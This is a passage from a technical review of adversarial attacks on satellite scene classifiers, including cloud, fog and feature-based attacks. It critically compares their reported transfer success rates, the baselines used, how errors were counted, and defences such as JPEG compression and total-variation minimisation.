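The UC Merced figure is a conditional success rate by Ma and colleagues' definition, but the NWPU-RESISC45 figure may not be. All eight of its component rates are exact multiples of 0.2%, which implies 500 images per victim classifier. Either they chose 500 images that each classifier labelled correctly, or they counted images that it already had wrong. AlexNet mislabels about 13% of the unaltered test images, so the choice could matter. Ma and colleagues left out the dataset's "cloud" class. A deployed classifier with such a class could reasonably label a clouded image "cloud", and a person might agree.

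The attack needs few queries, but this also suggests that the evolution does little. With 100 settings in the population, 207 queries amount to about two rounds, so many of the successful clouds must be random or simple recombinations of random clouds. Ma and colleagues do not report how often the best of 200 random clouds would succeed, so it is unclear how much the search improves on drawing clouds at random.

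VGG16 tended to label clouded UC Merced images "intersection", and DenseNet121 tended to label them "sparse residential", which is another instance of attack selectivity. All the networks mostly labelled baseball diamonds as golf courses, two classes that Ma and colleagues point out look alike. Some people might make the same mistake when cloud covers part of a small field, so whether the original label still fits the image matters as much as whether the cloud looks realistic.

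### How clouds transfer

The attack needs no queries to the target if the attacker runs the search on a surrogate. Ma and colleagues tested every pair of different classifiers as surrogate and target. For each surrogate, the table shows, as percentages, the success rate against the surrogate and the average transfer rate to the other seven classifiers.

| Surrogate | UC Merced, against itself | UC Merced, transfer | NWPU-RESISC45, against itself | NWPU-RESISC45, transfer |
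|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 84.99 | 47.86 | 91.40 | 66.68 |
| VGG16 | 87.12 | 44.31 | 95.00 | 58.29 |
| DenseNet121 | 88.14 | 42.35 | 95.40 | 63.07 |
| DenseNet201 | 89.39 | 44.55 | 91.80 | 70.22 |
| ResNet18 | 92.86 | 38.01 | 94.60 | 58.35 |
| AlexNet | 93.70 | 37.62 | 97.40 | 42.53 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 94.74 | 33.93 | 95.60 | 57.11 |
| Inception-v3 | 94.82 | 35.48 | 96.60 | 58.62 |

Transfer succeeded in 40.5% of cases on UC Merced and 59.4% on NWPU-RESISC45, averaged over all surrogates. These rates appear to cover only images that had fooled the surrogate. On UC Merced, for example, 345 clouds fooled VGG16, and all seven of its transfer rates are fractions of 345. Because the denominator is the same for every victim, it must include some images that the victim would have mislabelled even without a cloud.

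Adversarial clouds transfer best from the surrogates that clouds fool least often. Ma and colleagues suggest that more complex networks produce adversarial examples that generalise better. A simpler explanation is the stopping rule. The search ends at the surrogate's first error, so it finds stronger clouds on surrogates that are harder to fool. If this is right, an attacker could improve transfer from any surrogate by continuing the search after it succeeds. The stopping rule would also explain why ResNet18, one of the best surrogates in Xu and Ghamisi's tests with a fixed number of gradient steps, does poorly here.

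Ma and colleagues attribute the higher rates on NWPU-RESISC45 to its larger number of classes, which are harder to tell apart. Without a test of random clouds on the same victim models, we can't tell how much of the transfer is due to the optimised pattern and how much to cloud cover in general.

### Fog with a gradient

In April 2026, Zhuang and colleagues introduced FogFool, which replaces the search with gradients from a surrogate and needs no queries to the victim. They criticise the cloud attack because it does not support targeted attacks, gives no control over cloud density and requires training an extra network. The objection about density is only partly fair, since the cloud attack's settings include a bound on opacity.

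FogFool has three stages. It first generates a fog mask $C$ by adding up six layers of Perlin noise, each twice as fine as the previous one and half as strong. It then mixes the mask with white and blends it into the image:

$$F=0.8\,C+0.2,\qquad x_{adv}=0.6\,F+0.4\,x .$$

Finally, it adjusts the mask with 20 momentum steps of size 1/255 along the sign of the surrogate's accumulated gradient and blurs the mask slightly after each step. It does not limit the total change to the image.

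Zhuang and colleagues describe this as restricting the perturbation to structured fog. But only the starting mask comes from Perlin noise. The gradient steps then change every value of the mask separately, including separate values for red, green and blue. Substituting $F$ into the blending formula gives

$$x_{adv}=0.48\,C+0.12+0.4\,x ,$$

so the gradient with respect to the mask is 0.48 times the gradient with respect to the image, and its sign is the same. Apart from the blur, each step is therefore an ordinary momentum step on a hazy image. Twenty steps can move a mask value by at most 20/255 and the image by at most 9.6/255. FogFool amounts to a thick haze, which owes nothing to the surrogate, plus a smoothed adversarial perturbation of about the usual size.

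The blur smooths the perturbation. Over 20 steps, it spreads a change made in the first step over about three pixels in each direction (a standard deviation of $0.7\sqrt{20}\approx3.1$). Smoothing also improved the transfer of Liu and colleagues' local mixing attack. Zhuang and colleagues likewise attribute FogFool's transfer to low-frequency patterns that affect features shared by many networks.

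### FogFool's results

For the transfer test, Zhuang and colleagues generated the fog using ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 together as surrogates, then tested the images on five other classifiers. The table gives conditional success rates in per cent for FogFool and for the translation-invariant method, which was on average the strongest of the seven competing attacks.

| Victim | UC Merced, translation-invariant | UC Merced, FogFool | NWPU-RESISC45, translation-invariant | NWPU-RESISC45, FogFool |
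|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.41 | 44.20 | 48.44 | 74.64 |
| VGG16 | 40.56 | 41.84 | 73.67 | 76.13 |
| ResNet101 | 61.75 | 56.75 | 86.96 | 89.13 |
| DenseNet201 | 62.40 | 56.52 | 87.59 | 91.31 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.89 | 58.61 | 84.63 | 87.49 |
| Mean | 50.60 | 51.58 | 76.25 | 83.74 |

FogFool's lead depends heavily on AlexNet, the oldest network in the test. Without AlexNet, FogFool averages 53.4% on UC Merced, compared with 58.4% for the translation-invariant method, and its lead on NWPU-RESISC45 shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.8. FogFool also benefits from a haze that changes pixel values much more than its gradient steps do.

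Unlike Ma and colleagues, Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect of fog without optimisation. Most of their classifiers kept over 90% of their original accuracy at blending strengths up to 0.6, above which accuracy fell sharply. Plain fog therefore can't explain most of the errors for most of the networks, though it could explain much of the AlexNet result if AlexNet is one of the exceptions. Haze also reduces the scene's contrast to 40% of its original level, so a network that still labels the scene correctly may do so by a smaller margin, and a small perturbation may then change the label. Running the translation-invariant method on the same hazy images would show whether FogFool's optimisation adds anything beyond this effect.

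Zhuang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that FogFool changes the internal features of the surrogates and the victims in similar ways. They measured this similarity using centered kernel alignment, which gives a score between 0 and 1. FogFool had the highest average on both datasets, but on UC Merced its 0.3944 is practically the same as the next best attack's 0.3942. On NWPU-RESISC45, its largest lead in success over the translation-invariant method was against AlexNet, where its similarity score was slightly lower (0.2102, compared with 0.2168). Greater similarity therefore doesn't explain that lead. Part of the similarity may come from the haze, since covering an image in grey is likely to affect most networks in a similar way.

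Zhuang and colleagues chose FogFool's blending strength and number of steps after looking at results averaged over all their classifiers, including the five they later used as victims. This slightly weakens the claim that FogFool needs no knowledge of the victim.

With white-box access to the victim model, FogFool succeeds in 96.79% of untargeted attacks on UC Merced and 99.96% on NWPU-RESISC45. The targeted rates are 97.67% and 99.93%. The higher targeted rate on UC Merced is unexpected, because any successful targeted attack causes a misclassification and would also count as an untargeted success. The untargeted version evidently misses some of the errors available to it.

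### What "physical" means

Zhuang and colleagues call their fog "physically plausible" and write that it could pose a threat to real-world systems. In all their experiments, however, they blended a computed pattern into an existing image file, as Ma and colleagues did. Neither group produced real fog, photographed it or tested whether the pattern would survive the atmosphere and a camera. An attacker cannot arrange real fog pixel by pixel, so the attack requires access to the image file, as FGSM does. Czaja and colleagues also simulated their patches digitally, but an attacker could lay such a patch on the ground.

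The formulas also differ from real weather. Thin fog should leave the ground almost unchanged, and the cloud attack works this way because its opacity $M$ falls to zero in places. FogFool keeps the opacity at 60% everywhere and varies only the brightness of the fog. A ground pixel with a brightness of 0.5 becomes 0.8 where the mask is 1 but 0.32 where the mask is 0, so a gap in the fog darkens the ground instead of revealing it. Neither formula adds the shadow that a real cloud would cast.

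The generated clouds can also be too small to be realistic. A UC Merced image is about 77 metres wide, and the cloud attack fits thick and clear patches into that width, with detail down to about a metre. Most real clouds are far larger than the whole image, so an analyst who knows the ground width of a pixel might notice. The problem is smaller for the coarsest images in NWPU-RESISC45, which cover several kilometres.

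If the attacker can edit the image file anyway, the main reason to add clouds or fog instead of noise is that a person who inspects the image may not become suspicious. Neither weather paper reports testing this with human viewers. Both rely on example images and on the argument that clouds and fog are common in satellite data.

A basic test could follow *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which simulates natural damage to traffic signs and had 32 people rate the results for realism on a five-point scale. Each rater had unlimited time to view ten groups of images, each showing a real sign beside adversarial versions from three attacks. The paper also reports that stronger simulated damage fooled classifiers more often but made the image less similar to the original, so a success rate means little without a measure of realism at the same strength. For overhead images, the raters should include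 people who interpret satellite data professionally, and they should name the scene as well as rate its realism.

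## Success rates compared with white-box attacks

Black-box attacks succeed less often than white-box attacks, whether they add noise, clouds or fog. The size of the gap depends on the attack, the surrogate model, the victim model and how the experimenters count errors. The 2022 tables by Xu and Ghamisi and the 2025 tables for DMFAA by Peng and colleagues allow a close comparison.

### Reading a surrogate-by-victim table

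The next table gives raw success rates in per cent for I-FGSM on AID, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns. Xu and Ghamisi used these four networks as both surrogates and victims.

| Surrogate | AlexNet | ResNet18 | DenseNet121 | RegNetX-400MF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | **100** | 54.34 | 45.80 | 50.96 |
| ResNet18 | 47.80 | **99.98** | 75.92 | 56.06 |
| DenseNet121 | 41.42 | 74.58 | **99.52** | 51.22 |
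| RegNetX-400MF | 27.94 | 36.08 | 34.48 | **99.96** |

In the bold cells, the surrogate and the victim are the same network, so the attack is white-box. The other cells show transfer results.

Each row shows how well one set of adversarial images works on different victims, and each column shows how much the success rate against one victim drops when the attacker has to use a surrogate. Against ResNet18, for example, I-FGSM succeeds in 99.98% of cases with full access but in only 36.08% to 74.58% when one of the other three networks is the surrogate, a drop of 25 to 64 percentage points.

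For I-FGSM, the four bold white-box cells average 99.9% and the other twelve average 49.7%. The corresponding averages are 71.6% and 19.5% for FGSM, and 96.8% and 76.1% for Mixcut-Attack, which targets the surrogate's shallow features. (Unless a source is given, averages in this section are calculated from the published figures.) Every network appears equally often as surrogate and as victim, so one weak network can't distort the comparison. Without access to the victim, the average success rate falls by about 50 points for both I-FGSM and FGSM, and by about 21 for Mixcut-Attack.

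### Seven attacks from one surrogate

Xu and Ghamisi also tested five networks that never served as surrogates, so each surrogate has eight other victim networks. The next table gives the results of all seven of their attacks on AID with ResNet18 as the surrogate, again as raw percentages.

| Attack | White-box, on ResNet18 | Mean of eight other victims | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.16 | 27.7 | 22.52 | 38.58 |
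| Jitter | 96.00 | 30.4 | 24.22 | 39.38 |
| TPGD | 75.44 | 51.4 | 40.18 | 60.50 |
| C&W | 100 | 59.5 | 45.72 | 70.50 |
| I-FGSM | 99.98 | 63.6 | 47.80 | 75.92 |
| Mixup-Attack | 94.50 | 82.0 | 75.60 | 92.08 |
| Mixcut-Attack | 99.98 | 85.3 | 76.52 | 90.40 |

White-box success rates don't reliably predict success on the other victims. I-FGSM and Mixcut-Attack have identical white-box rates but differ by 22 points on the other victims. TPGD is the weakest white-box attack on ResNet18, 20 points below Jitter, yet it transfers far better than Jitter. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (Yu, Ghamisi and Xu, 2023) describes TPGD as raising the KL divergence between the network's predictions for the original and the altered image. Neither this objective nor the feature loss in Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack aims directly at an error on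 the true label.

Changing the surrogate changes these averages a good deal, but leaves the white-box rates nearly alone.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM, white-box | I-FGSM, other eight | Mixcut-Attack, white-box | Mixcut-Attack, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 48.0 | 94.66 | 72.9 |
| ResNet18 | 99.98 | 63.6 | 99.98 | 85.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.52 | 59.3 | 99.98 | 85.2 |
| RegNetX-400MF | 99.96 | 36.2 | 92.76 | 68.8 |

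Each row averages over a slightly different set of eight victims, because the surrogate is excluded from its own average. On the five victims common to all rows, ResNet18 is still the best surrogate for both attacks and RegNetX-400MF the worst, so quoting only the ResNet18 row gives the most favourable results. Success rates vary across surrogates by about 27 points for I-FGSM and 17 for Mixcut-Attack, so Mixcut-Attack is both the better attack and the less sensitive to the choice of surrogate.

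The drop from white-box to black-box success also varies by dataset. On UC Merced, with ResNet18 as the surrogate, I-FGSM's success rate falls from 100% to an average of 42.3%, and Mixcut-Attack's falls from 97.05% to 72.5%. Both drops are larger than on AID.

### DMFAA and victims of other designs

All nine networks in Xu and Ghamisi's transfer tables are convolutional. Peng and colleagues attacked a wider range of models, including transformers, CLIP-based classifiers and Mamba models. Their text mentions fourteen victim models, but their tables list thirteen. The competing attacks used an ordinary ResNet50 as the surrogate, while their own attack, DMFAA, used a ResNet50 trained as part of the attack to imitate Mamba.

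Their averages include ResNet50 as a victim and so mix two kinds of result, which the next table separates. BFA is another attack on internal features. All figures are raw success rates in per cent.

| Attack | ResNet50 victim: AID | UC Merced | NWPU-RESISC45 | Mean of 12 others: AID | UC Merced | NWPU-RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.00 | 82.86 | 59.11 | 32.6 | 29.2 | 35.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 92.33 | 84.76 | 77.33 | 54.4 | 41.8 | 52.5 |
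| BFA | 99.33 | 96.67 | 98.00 | 79.8 | 64.3 | 75.3 |
| SFCoT | 100 | 95.24 | 99.78 | 81.1 | 65.3 | 73.9 |
| DMFAA | 94.67 | 85.71 | 92.89 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 89.9 |

DMFAA's published average success rate on AID is 86.00%, and it falls to 85.3% when ResNet50 is left out. The competing attacks' averages fall further because ResNet50 was their surrogate. DMFAA's lead over the next best attack therefore grows from the published 3.49, 7.54 and 13.09 points on the three datasets to about 4.2, 9.0 and 14.6. Leaving out Mamba-l as well, because its design served as DMFAA's teacher, reduces the lead to about 3.3, 6.9 and 12.0 points.

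DMFAA takes its gradients from a student network taught by a Mamba model, which is separate from the ordinary ResNet50 it attacks. Its ResNet50 figures therefore measure transfer between two networks of the same architecture. Peng and colleagues describe DMFAA as keeping a high success rate in white-box attacks, but their tables contain no white-box result for it.

Grouping the twelve other victims by design shows where the lead comes from.

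| Victims | AID, SFCoT | AID, DMFAA | UC Merced, SFCoT | UC Merced, DMFAA | NWPU-RESISC45, SFCoT | NWPU-RESISC45, DMFAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional | 93.8 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 82.8 | 88.6 | 93.5 |
| Three transformers | 78.2 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 91.1 |
| Two CLIP classifiers | 80.0 | 85.0 | 73.6 | 86.2 | 76.2 | 90.4 |
| Two Mamba models | 54.5 | 68.7 | 25.0 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 78.8 |

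DMFAA does no better than SFCoT against convolutional victims on AID, and it does worse on UC Merced. Nearly all of its advantage over SFCoT comes from attacks on other architectures, especially Mamba. Mamba models are still the hardest to fool with either attack on all three datasets. An attacker with a convolutional surrogate can fool an unknown convolutional network on AID about 94% of the time, a few percentage points below the white-box success rate, but should expect a much lower success rate against a Mamba model.

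The learned transformations that Fu and colleagues published in June 2026 may transfer even better, but their abstract gives no success rates to compare with these.

### Errors that the attack did not cause

Both papers count every mislabelled image as a success, including those the victim classifier mislabelled before the attack. This inflates success rates more when the classifier is less accurate. On NWPU-RESISC45, the CLIP classifier with a ResNet50 encoder labels 50.22% of unaltered images correctly, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 49.78%.

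PGD's raw success rates are misleading because they make the attack look more effective against a model it had no access to than against its own surrogate. The rate is 68.00% against the CLIP classifier, which PGD attacked by transfer, and 59.11% against ResNet50, the surrogate.

To remove the old errors, let $e$ be the victim's error rate on unaltered images, $S$ the raw success rate and $C$ the conditional success rate. Let $h$ be the share of existing errors that the attack happens to correct. Then

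$$S=(1-e)\,C+e\,(1-h),\qquad\text{so}\qquad C=\frac{S-e(1-h)}{1-e}.$$

The published tables don't give $h$. Setting it to zero gives the lowest possible value,

$$C_0=\frac{S-e}{1-e}.$$

The CLIP classifier's rates are consistent with a test set of 450 images, of which it labels 226 correctly and 224 wrongly before the attack. It mislabels 306 under PGD and 429 under DMFAA. If all 224 original errors remain, PGD causes 82 new errors and DMFAA causes 205, which are 36% and 91% of the 226 images originally labeled correctly. If PGD had accidentally corrected 20 of the original errors, it would have caused 102 new ones, and its rate would be 45%. Such corrections should be fairly rare, because the attack pushes the surrogate away from the true label whether or not the victim originally classified the image correctly.

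The next table applies the same calculation to five victims on NWPU-RESISC45. The conditional figures are the minimum values $C_0$, in per cent.

| Victim | Errors without attack | PGD, raw | PGD, conditional | DMFAA, raw | DMFAA, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 3.11 | 22.22 | 19.7 | 98.22 | 98.2 |
| ViT | 29.56 | 55.33 | 36.6 | 87.11 | 81.7 |
| CLIP, ResNet50 encoder | 49.78 | 68.00 | 36.3 | 95.33 | 90.7 |
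| CLIP, transformer encoder | 27.11 | 39.33 | 16.8 | 85.56 | 80.2 |
| Mamba-b | 4.89 | 9.11 | 4.4 | 76.89 | 75.7 |

The correction can reverse a ranking. PGD has a much higher raw success rate against the transformer version of CLIP than against ResNet18, but a slightly lower conditional success rate. The correction lowers PGD's rate on its own surrogate only from 59.11% to 57%, so the white-box attack is ahead again, as expected.

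Raw rates also overstate the success of weak attacks more than that of strong ones. If neither of two attacks corrects any of the classifier's errors, the difference between their conditional rates is the raw difference divided by $1-e$. For the CLIP classifier with the ResNet50 encoder, DMFAA's lead over PGD is 27 points in raw rates and 54 in conditional rates. Over all twelve victims on NWPU-RESISC45, conditioning lowers PGD's average from 35.1% to 24.8%, but DMFAA's only from 89.9% to 88.1%. DMFAA's lead over BFA, its closest competitor there, grows from 14.6 points to about 17.

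Xu and Ghamisi's victims were more accurate, so converting to conditional rates changes their figures less. With ResNet18 as the surrogate on AID, the eight other victims mislabel 6.5% of unaltered images on average. The minimum conditional success rates are about 23% for FGSM, 61% for I-FGSM and 84% for Mixcut-Attack. The conversion lowers FGSM's rate by five points. If FGSM corrects no existing errors, those errors make up almost a quarter of its apparent success.

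### How strong the baselines were

A white-box attack is a useful benchmark only if it comes close to the best result possible with full access to the model, and Peng and colleagues' PGD attack doesn't appear to. Their ResNet50 classified all the unaltered AID images correctly, and PGD still failed on 19% of them, although they report using 30 steps and a perturbation budget of 16. On NWPU-RESISC45, it failed on about 41%.

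Other results suggest that PGD should do much better. In the aircraft experiments described earlier, PGD with the same budget fooled its own surrogate every time. Mei and colleagues ran white-box attacks on a range of AID classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. An attack they abbreviate as AA (presumably AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks) left even the most robust classifier with less than 0.05% accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' own tables, SFCoT fooled ResNet50 on every AID image, so a successful perturbation existed for each one.

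The simplest of several possible explanations is that the surrogate and the victim were two separately trained ResNet50s, which would make the supposed white-box figures transfer results. The ablation on DMFAA's teachers gives some evidence of a separate copy, but in the ablation rather than in the main AID experiment. Its MI-FGSM baseline uses an undistilled ResNet50 as the surrogate, which should repeat the main experiment. The success rate against the ResNet50 victim is 72.67% in the ablation and 92.33% in the main table, while the averages against the other twelve victims are 52.3% and 54.4%. This is roughly what one would expect if the surrogate was the victim itself in the main experiment and a separate copy in the ablation. In that case, the main experiment's PGD attack was white-box, and its weakness still needs explaining.

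The attack settings are another possible explanation. Peng and colleagues give a budget, step size and number of steps for generating adversarial examples, but do not say whether the competing attacks used them. Their separate test of white-box attacks on four architectures used only 10 iterations. The PGD example in Torchattacks, a common library of attack code, uses a budget of 8/255 and 10 steps of 1/255, which is half the budget and a third of the steps that Peng and colleagues give for generating adversarial examples. Nothing shows that they ran PGD this way, but someone who copied the example would get a weaker baseline.

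A numerical problem could also have stopped PGD. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the network's probability for the true label approaches 1, and if the computer rounds the gradient to zero, a step along its sign leaves the image unchanged. This is conceivable on AID, where ResNet50, ResNet18 and DenseNet161 all classified the same images perfectly. A network with a true accuracy of 97% would get 300 random images right only about once in 9,000 tries, so these networks were exceptionally good or the test images were exceptionally easy for them. The explanation fits NWPU-RESISC45 less well, because ResNet50 was less accurate there and PGD did even worse. Repeating PGD with a loss on the raw scores would test whether rounding was the cause.

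This makes little difference to the comparison between DMFAA and SFCoT, since SFCoT reached 95% to 100% on its own surrogate, but it does affect comparisons with PGD. The 53-point difference between DMFAA and PGD on AID reflects DMFAA's better transfer, but it may also reflect a PGD baseline that did not work properly. PGD is known to transfer badly even when it works.

A strong result from one white-box attack also doesn't establish how vulnerable a victim is. In Mei and colleagues' tests on AID, the vision transformer ViT-B/32 was the most robust network against C&W, but no vision transformer was among the five most robust against ten-step PGD. ViT-B/16 was the most robust against the version of FGSM marked "s", which probably means small, and a convolutional ResNeXt was the most robust against the other two versions. A white-box ceiling is more reliable if it comes from the strongest of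 several attacks on each victim.

### Budgets, steps and test images

On AID, Mixcut-Attack has an average success rate of 85.3% over eight victim models, and DMFAA has the same average over twelve. The experiments differ in almost every other respect, so the matching averages don't show that the attacks are equally effective.

| | Xu and Ghamisi | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images, AID | 5,000 | 300 |
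| Attacked images, UC Merced | 1,050 | 210 |
| Attacked images, NWPU-RESISC45 | none | 450 |
| Stated budget | 1 | 16 |
| Step size | 1 | 1 |
| Steps | 5 | 30 |
| Victims in the average | 8 convolutional | 5 convolutional, 7 of other designs |
| Their accuracy on unaltered AID images, in per cent | 89.74–96.30 | 75.67–100 |

The image counts in the right-hand column are inferred from the published success rates, which are all multiples of 1/300 on AID, 1/210 on UC Merced and 1/450 on NWPU-RESISC45. These fractions correspond to ten images per class in each dataset. A success rate of 85% has a margin of error of about four points either way with 300 images, and about one point with 5,000. DMFAA's 14-point lead over SFCoT against Mamba-b on AID amounts to 42 images and is unlikely to be chance, but its 1.3-point deficit against ResNet18 amounts to four images and could easily be chance.

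The budgets are harder to compare. Xu and Ghamisi set both the budget and the step size to 1 but do not give a unit. IARAI's public page for the code doesn't give one either, and none of the attack commands it lists sets a budget. The 1 may mean one of the 255 steps in an image file, but this is unverified.

That reading would imply very small changes. Under Xu and Ghamisi's momentum rule, only one pixel value moves by the full step. If the gradients followed a normal distribution, a typical value would move about a seventh as far, and five steps in the same direction would add up to 0.7 of a brightness level. If a few gradients were very large, most values would move even less, and rounding to whole levels would erase much of the change. It is hard to believe that changes this small would fool eight other networks 85% of the time. A larger unit seems more likely, perhaps one that applies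 after the software has rescaled the image for the network.

Even without the attack script, anyone can measure how much the images were changed, because the UAE-RS images and the originals are both public. Subtracting one from the other gives the largest and average change. This works for Mixcut-Attack on ResNet18 but not for the other six attacks on scene classifiers, because all the scene images in UAE-RS come from Mixcut-Attack.

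Even if the unit of the perturbation budget were known, giving FGSM and I-FGSM the same value would not make them directly comparable, because Xu and Ghamisi's formula lets I-FGSM's five steps change an image more than FGSM's single step. The later paper by Yu and colleagues, including Xu and Ghamisi, divides the budget by the number of steps, so the two attacks make changes of similar size. The difference in total change may explain part of I-FGSM's 36-point advantage over FGSM in the ResNet18 transfer table.

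Peng and colleagues also measured image quality with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Averaged over the three datasets, DMFAA and SFCoT both score 0.151, while PGD scores 0.208. DMFAA therefore transfers better than SFCoT without changing the images more visibly overall, though on NWPU-RESISC45, where its lead is largest, its images are somewhat less similar to the originals (0.162, compared with 0.177 for SFCoT).

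All of these scores are surprisingly low for a budget of 16. If the noise is unrelated to the image and leaves its average brightness alone, the index is roughly

$$\mathrm{SSIM}\approx\frac{2\sigma^2+58.5}{2\sigma^2+58.5+s^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the pixel values within a window, $s$ is that of the noise, and 58.5 is the usual constant for images with 255 steps. Noise that moves every value by the full 16 has $s=16$. For a moderately textured window with $\sigma=20$, the index is 0.77, and even for a completely blank one it is 0.19. DMFAA's scores of 0.143 to 0.162 are below the value for a blank picture. Either the images changed by more than 16 steps or Peng and colleagues calculated the index on a different scale. The scores can still rank the attacks against one another, but they cannot confirm the budget. Peng and colleagues do acknowledge that the changes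 are not completely invisible to the eye.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Measuring how much an attack's success rate drops without access to the victim model requires white-box and black-box results on the same trained victim. Comparing the success rate on the surrogate with an average over other networks mixes the effect of lacking access with differences between the networks. The white-box result should come from the strongest of several attacks, run for enough steps that adding more makes no difference. If that attack fails on images where another succeeds within the same perturbation budget, its success rate is not yet an upper bound.

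Black-box and white-box attacks should be tested on the same images, all of which the victim model labelled correctly before the attack. To average over several victims, the experimenter can use only images that every victim labelled correctly, or report a separate success rate for each victim on the images it labelled correctly. Every attack should keep the total change to the saved file, measured after rounding and in a stated unit, within the same limit. Attacks that work outside such a limit, such as adding clouds or fog, should be compared at equal realism as judged by people.

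Comparing how well black-box attacks transfer also requires using the same surrogate for each attack. DMFAA and SFCoT differ in both attack and surrogate, so DMFAA's lead could come from either or both. Running SFCoT on the Mamba-taught ResNet50, or DMFAA's feature attack on the ordinary ResNet50, would separate the two effects. The number of gradient calculations should be equal or at least reported, and each attack should be tuned with the same effort on networks that are not among the victims. The experimenter should then repeat the whole comparison with several surrogates and training runs, since changing only the surrogate moved I-FGSM's average on AID from 36% to 64%.

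## Defences and preprocessing

Most of the success rates so far are for victims that classify exactly the pixel values the attacker saved. A working system may compress, resize or smooth the image first, and each of these steps also changes the perturbation. Some owners add such steps as a defence because these do not require changing the classifier.

### What preprocessing does to a perturbation

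JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, and range from 10 to 121 in the standard brightness table at quality 50. If a perturbation randomly moves every value in a block up or down by 16, its strength in each pattern has a standard deviation of 16. That is enough to change the broad patterns, whose steps are near 10. Where the step is near 100, rounding usually erases the perturbation unless the image has strong fine detail. JPEG therefore removes fine noise but leaves much of a smooth perturbation in place.

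Quantisation rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels, which makes a perturbation coarser but doesn't weaken it on average. With three bits there are eight levels, about 36 apart. Lowering a value from 100 to 84 moves its rounded value from 109 to 73, so a change of 16 becomes a change of 36. Lowering a value from 110 to 94 has no effect, because both round to 109. If pixel values are spread evenly, lowering them all by 16 moves about 44% of them to the next level, so the average change is still 16.

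Total-variation minimisation (TVM, which some papers call "total variance" minimisation) discards a random set of pixels and rebuilds the image $z$ from the rest:

$$\min_z\;\|m\odot(z-x)\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels it keeps, and $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother image, with less noise but also less texture.

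An attacker who knows the preprocessing step $P$ and the victim's weights can follow the gradient of $J(\theta,P(x),y)$, using a smooth approximation wherever $P$ rounds. A query-free attacker doesn't know whether the owner uses JPEG at quality 25, JPEG at quality 90 or no compression, and so can't tune the perturbation to the victim's pipeline. The attacker can still include several likely preprocessing steps among the random transformations applied to the surrogate's input.

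Ordinary resizing may matter as much as any deliberate defence. Peng and colleagues resized all their images to 224 × 224 pixels, whereas AID images are 600 × 600. If an attacker alters the full-size file and the pipeline shrinks it by averaging, each new pixel combines about seven original ones, which reduces independent pixel noise of size 16 to about 6.

### Transferred attacks after preprocessing

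In 2025, Peng and colleagues generated adversarial images, processed them, and measured the attacks' success rates again. The table gives raw success rates in per cent, averaged over thirteen victim models.

| Attack | AID, no defence | AID, TVM | AID, quantisation | UC Merced, no defence | UC Merced, TVM | UC Merced, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.31 | 31.26 | 37.62 | 33.30 | 27.25 | 26.19 |
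| MI-FGSM | 57.28 | 51.31 | 56.44 | 45.09 | 40.81 | 39.85 |
| SFCoT | 82.51 | 79.62 | 81.69 | 67.62 | 65.97 | 64.98 |
| DMFAA | 86.00 | 82.67 | 85.69 | 75.16 | 73.74 | 73.99 |

None of these steps defends well against DMFAA, whose average on AID falls from 86.00% to 82.67% after TVM and to 85.69% after quantisation. Quantisation has a tiny effect, as the arithmetic above predicts, assuming the paper's "depth" of 3 means three bits.

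Much of PGD's loss under TVM is on ResNet50, its own surrogate, where its success rate drops from 81% to 54%. This makes PGD appear to lose more than DMFAA. Against the other twelve victims, TVM lowers PGD's average success rate by 3.2 points and DMFAA's by 3.4. PGD's drop is a tenth of its successes against those victims, a larger share than DMFAA loses.

Preprocessing can also cause errors. After TVM, PGD's success rate rose from 12.00% to 22.00% against Mamba-b and from 11.00% to 21.33% against Mamba-l. The smoothing probably removed texture that the Mamba models needed rather than strengthening the perturbation, and PGD's raw success rate includes the resulting errors. Quantisation likewise raised PGD's success rate against nine of the twelve victims other than ResNet50.

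Separating the two effects requires each victim's accuracy on unaltered images after the same preprocessing, which Peng and colleagues do not report. If TVM alone made Mamba-b mislabel 10% of unaltered images, PGD's 22% would correspond to a conditional success rate of at least 13%, close to the 11% it had without the defence. An owner also needs this accuracy figure because most images that reach a classifier have not been attacked, so a defence that lowers accuracy on them by ten points has a serious drawback.

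### Clouds and fog after preprocessing

Both weather papers tested JPEG compression at quality 50 and TVM on UC Merced, but they used images crafted against the victim model itself, so their results don't show how well transferred clouds or fog still fool the victim after this preprocessing.

In 2024, Ma and colleagues compared their cloud attack with Square Attack and with BIM, the basic iterative method. Without any defence, the cloud attack's success rate was at least ten percentage points lower than Square Attack's against ResNet101, DenseNet121 and DenseNet201. After preprocessing, the cloud attack and Square Attack had similar success rates on these networks. TVM worked against all three attacks, but JPEG had very little effect on BIM.

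Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2026 that JPEG was highly effective against PGD, a very similar attack. On ResNet50, it cut the success rate of PGD from 100% to 21.6%, of AutoAttack from 100% to 28.1%, and of their own attack, FogFool, from 96.62% to 30.1%. A difference in perturbation size could explain the conflict with Ma and colleagues' result, but only if Zhuang and colleagues ran PGD with a smaller perturbation. Ma and colleagues' listed settings already limit BIM to changing a pixel value by at most about 6 out of 255. Alternatively, PGD may have produced a pattern that JPEG removes more easily.

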